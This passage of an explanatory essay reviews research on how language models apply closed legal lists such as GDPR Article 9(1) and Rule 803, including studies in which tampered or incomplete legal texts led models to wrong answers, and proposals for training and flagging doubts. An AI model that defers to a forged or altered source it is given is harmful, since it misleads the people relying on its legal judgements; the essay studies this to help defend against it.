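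The fall was largest for hearsay, at 21 points. Rule 803 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lists kinds of out-of-court statement that a court may admit. But in *Crawford v. Washington*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution excludes some statements against a criminal defendant even if the rules of evidence allow them. According to the author, the models applied *Crawford* when they worked from memory but ignored it once Rule 803 was in the prompt.

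That explanation is open to doubt. The LegalBench hearsay questions, as Guha and colleagues published them, ask whether a piece of evidence meets the definition of hearsay. That step comes before both the exceptions in Rule 803 and *Crawford*, so a model given a list of exceptions may have answered the wrong question. The result is good evidence that a partial text can mislead a model, but weaker evidence that the text displaced a precedent the model knew. The statute is also a poor fit for the other two topics, because courts developed the tests that decide them.

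Receiving the statute lowered scores by up to 12.1 points for models told to reason as textualists, who go by the written words, but by as little as 3.8 points for models told to reason as legal realists, who consider broader principles and practical effects. An instruction to read literally, which helps with the salary record, therefore made an incomplete text more damaging.

### Altered texts

Someone may also have tampered with the text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no text, with the true texts, and with altered texts. The alterations changed details such as effective dates and exceptions so that the texts implied a wrong answer without stating it.

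| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral, 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, and most of the models scored below that with altered texts because they followed the documents to the answer that the alterations implied. Literal adherence requires this behavior.

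Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. Their figures support this only loosely, because Qwen3-8B resisted slightly better than Qwen3-4B and the two gpt-oss models scored almost the same. Llama resisted best, but it made the least use of the true texts. The problem also occurs outside law. On medical questions with altered texts, the gpt-oss models got 52% and 55% right, but the other five models got only 11% to 19%.

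The prompt allowed the models to discount a text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading, but it is hard to say how they should have noticed the problem. A lawyer given a competent forgery of an obscure regulation, with no access to the original, would probably apply it too. Warnings in the prompt are an unreliable defence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews experiments in which instructions failed to undo the effect of misleading information, along with one in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer. A company can avoid most of this problem by having a program compare the text with the official version before the model receives it.

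### Closed lists with open words

Some lists are open, like HIPAA's eighteen identifiers, which end with a catch-all. But a model can also read a closed list too literally. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required people in certain public posts to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, and these could include the name of a spouse or partner. Names are not on the list in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, but the Court held in 2022 that the article applied because a partner's name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation.

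The ruling establishes that a record can match an item on the existing list by inference as well as by direct statement. It does not add any items. The bare salary record still doesn't match, because nobody can infer a listed trait from €3,400 a month. A bank statement that shows a monthly payment to a political party does match, as does the payslip that shows union dues. A training set therefore needs some financial records that match and some that don't, or the model may learn that financial records never match.

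How far inference may go is less clear. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a lunch order can suggest religion. If every weak clue counted, the article would cover most personal data, so someone has to decide which clues are strong enough. Neither the list nor the ruling defines this precisely.

Even experts disagree on some questions. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine models translated ten EU provisions into formal logic, and researchers searched for cases where the translations gave different results. One case was an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it, and so does the legal commentary. A training label of "prohibited" or "allowed" would teach a model one side's view as if the text had settled the question.

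Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe the danger of such labels. When a term has several legitimate meanings and a model silently picks one, the choice applies to every case the model handles, and people have no appeal process or published reasoning they could use to contest it. Their examples include an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts". They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful, but they object to the loss of debate that can follow.

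### Text and purpose

Legal interpreters have also long disputed whether a literal reading is right. Textualists argue that the legislature enacted words, often after hard bargaining, and never voted on the purposes that people later attribute to them. They add that citizens can plan around words they can read, and that a judge who goes beyond those words replaces the legislature's choices with personal ones. On this view, if salaries deserve special protection, the legislature can add them. Some judges and scholars hope that evidence from language models about what words ordinarily mean will leave less to a judge's subjective choice. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise.

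Purposivists reply that legislators use general words to achieve an aim in situations they can't fully foresee, so a reading that defeats the aim is disloyal to them even if it fits the dictionary. Protecting data about sexual orientation would achieve little if a public website could name a man's husband. American courts have an *absurdity doctrine*, which lets them disregard or modify a provision when applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse.

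On closed lists, textualists and purposivists disagree mostly about how broadly to read each item. A textualist can accept the Lithuanian ruling, because Article 9(1) uses the word "revealing" for several of its categories, and data can reveal something indirectly. A purposivist would have trouble adding finances, because the drafters mentioned people's economic situation in the preamble but left it off the list. Training a model not to add items to a list therefore doesn't commit a developer to textualism, as long as the labels for each item follow the courts' interpretations.

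In the five experiments of *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), some models' judgements about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's judgements do. A training set in which purpose never matters might weaken this skill, so a developer who wants to keep it should include open rules whose correct verdicts depend on purpose.

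### More rigid than judges

Most of the evidence in earlier sections is about models that give the rule too little weight. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found a model that seemed to follow the law more strictly than professionals. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

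Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. Law students had responded the same way, while judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. The researchers tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, asked which state's law governs a car accident, with a fixed rule in some versions of the problem and a flexible standard in others. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without error, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner. But an "error" here means a departure from the law as written, and a flexible standard may give a judge discretion to depart from its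 most obvious reading.

These results don't contradict the evidence of over-inclusion. A model can be unaffected by sympathy for a defendant and still be influenced by its beliefs about what a field treats as sensitive. The legal rules in both experiments were also consistent with the models' training. Posner argues that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, in which judges say that they follow precedent. A model that follows precedent may therefore be acting on its prior. Neither experiment tested the difficult case, in which the literal text of a rule contradicts what the model has learned.

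Posner sees the rigidity as a possible weakness, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Whether it is a weakness depends on the job. A judge has authority to depart from the obvious reading, must give reasons, and can be reversed on appeal. A payroll clerk who checks records against Article 9(1) has no such authority, and neither does a model doing the clerk's work. If the result seems unjust, the clerk should apply the article and tell someone.

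### Writing down how to interpret

Developers can reduce the room for interpretation before training begins. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes two steps borrowed from law. The developer first revises any rule that reasonable interpreters disagree about, as an agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The developer then adds instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the canons that guide judges.

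He and colleagues measured disagreement with *entropy*. For two verdicts, with a share p of interpreters choosing one of them:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the interpreters split evenly, about 0.47 when nine out of ten agree, and 0 when all agree. Both steps significantly reduced entropy on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

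For Article 9(1), the added instruction might be, "Treat the list as complete. A record matches an item if it states the trait or allows a reader to infer it with reasonable confidence." This would exclude the salary and include the partner's name. It also lets a lawyer check the drafter's choice about inference, just as a Rulemapping question tree does for each element.

Interpreters can agree and still be wrong, as can the two sets of labels in CoPE's procedure, so the method also needs near misses whose correct verdicts a lawyer has established.

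### Training a model to resist the text

Another response to bad texts is to train the model to recognise when it should ignore them. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces a method called Knowledgeable-R1, which extends the GRPO algorithm described earlier. For each question, the model writes some answers without a document and some with it. Training then does three things:

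1. It rewards correct answers written without the document.
2. It rewards correct answers written with the document.
3. It takes the answers from memory, places them after a prompt that includes the document, and makes them more probable there if they are correct and less probable if they are wrong.

Because documents are usually helpful, the last step would mostly penalise relying on memory. The method therefore multiplies those penalties by a factor β, which training adjusts between 0.01 and 1. On ConFiQA, the collection of altered facts from the section on preference pairs, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps. The model then received almost no penalty for keeping a wrong answer from memory when a document contradicted it.

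In the table, "ordinary GRPO" means training only on answers written with the document. Both methods used an equal mix of accurate and false documents.

| Model and type of question | Accurate document: ordinary GRPO | Accurate document: Knowledgeable-R1 | False document: ordinary GRPO | False document: Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one step | 80.0% | 80.9% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
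| Qwen2.5-7B, several steps | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several conflicts | 77.4% | 75.5% | 19.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one step | 82.6% | 80.0% | 39.3% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several steps | 78.1% | 73.8% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several conflicts | 79.7% | 80.2% | 35.7% | 41.1% |

The researchers write in the abstract that accurate documents cause no degradation, but scores with them fell in four of the six comparisons, by up to 4.3 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge a gap and report that giving more weight to answers written with the document closes it while preserving most of the benefit against false documents.

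For closed rules, the last two columns show the larger problem. Bi and colleagues used the same collection to train the opposite behaviour. When an altered text contradicts a known fact, Context-DPO rewards the model for following the text, while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards it for rejecting the text. A model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 cannot tell a counterfactual rule from a false document, so if a company adds finances to its own list of protected data, the model might base its verdicts on the official Article 9(1) instead.

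The method can also judge the document only against the model's memory. That makes some sense for facts, but a rule that conflicts with that memory may simply be new, as when a statute has been amended and the model learned the old version. On one set of questions where the model's memory was wrong and the document was right, accuracy was lower with Knowledgeable-R1 (69.1%) than with ordinary GRPO (72.2%), although on another set it was 1 point higher.

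### A conditional target

A better target is a model that follows a closed rule when the text is authoritative, current and complete. If the model has a specific reason to doubt one of those conditions, and so to think the text doesn't settle the case, it should report that separately from the verdict that follows from the supplied text.

| Case and supplied text | Verdict under that text | Flag |
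|---|---|---|
| Salary, official Article 9(1) | Not covered | None |
| Salary, a company's "Rule A" that lists finances | Covered | None |
| Salary, a text headed "GDPR, Article 9(1)" that lists finances | Covered | Differs from the official text |
| Partner's name in a published declaration, official Article 9(1) | Covered | Relies on a court's reading |
| Blood sample from March 2017, current German section | Lawful | Wrong version for the date |
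| Out-of-court statement against a defendant, Rule 803 only | Admissible if an exception fits | Constitutional limit missing |
| Police system that sorts people by race, Article 5 of the AI Act | No single verdict | Experts disagree |

Separating flags from the verdict keeps the model from applying its domain prior in the form of a doubt about the text. If a doubt could change the verdict, a model could decide that the drafters overlooked finances and that the list is therefore incomplete, much as Jang and colleagues' reasoning models treated unusual puzzle conditions as mistakes. A flag should therefore have to name a concrete ground, such as a later version, a higher-ranking rule, a court decision or an undefined term, rather than a belief that the list ought to include something.

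A flagged verdict is conditional, and the company shouldn't act on it until someone has resolved the doubt. In the blood sample case, "lawful" is correct under the supplied section but wrong for the driver. A system that passed on only the verdict would leave out the doubt, which is the important part.

The contradictory training sets described earlier need only a few additions. The developer already knows which texts are altered, so a program can label the flags as well as the verdicts. The same altered list should appear under a company's name, where it needs no flag, and under the GDPR's name, where it does. The same article should appear with facts from before and after an amendment. In reinforcement learning, the reward could be the verdict score multiplied by the flag score, each 1 or 0, so that a model can't make up for a verdict driven by its priors with a sensible warning.

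False alarms could make the flags useless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts contain a defective text, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong, and reviewers will soon stop reading them. The training data therefore needs many rules that are surprising but sound, so that the model learns not to flag them.

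The model shouldn't have to judge authenticity and dates from memory if a program can look them up. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models answered questions about the GDPR almost perfectly, but most of their citations of Saudi Arabia's data protection law were fabricated. The models gave at least 80% confidence for 91% of the fabrications. Such a model might detect a forged GDPR Article 9(1) but miss a forged Saudi article, while sounding just as certain. A database of official versions can catch both, which leaves the model to flag missing case law and disputed terms.

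No published experiment appears to have trained a model on this combined target. A first experiment could reuse the near-miss test with its two headings, the GDPR and a company's "Rule A". Only the flags should differ between the headings, not the verdicts. If the verdicts on the salary move back towards the official article whenever the heading mentions the GDPR, the model's doubts are still affecting its verdicts.
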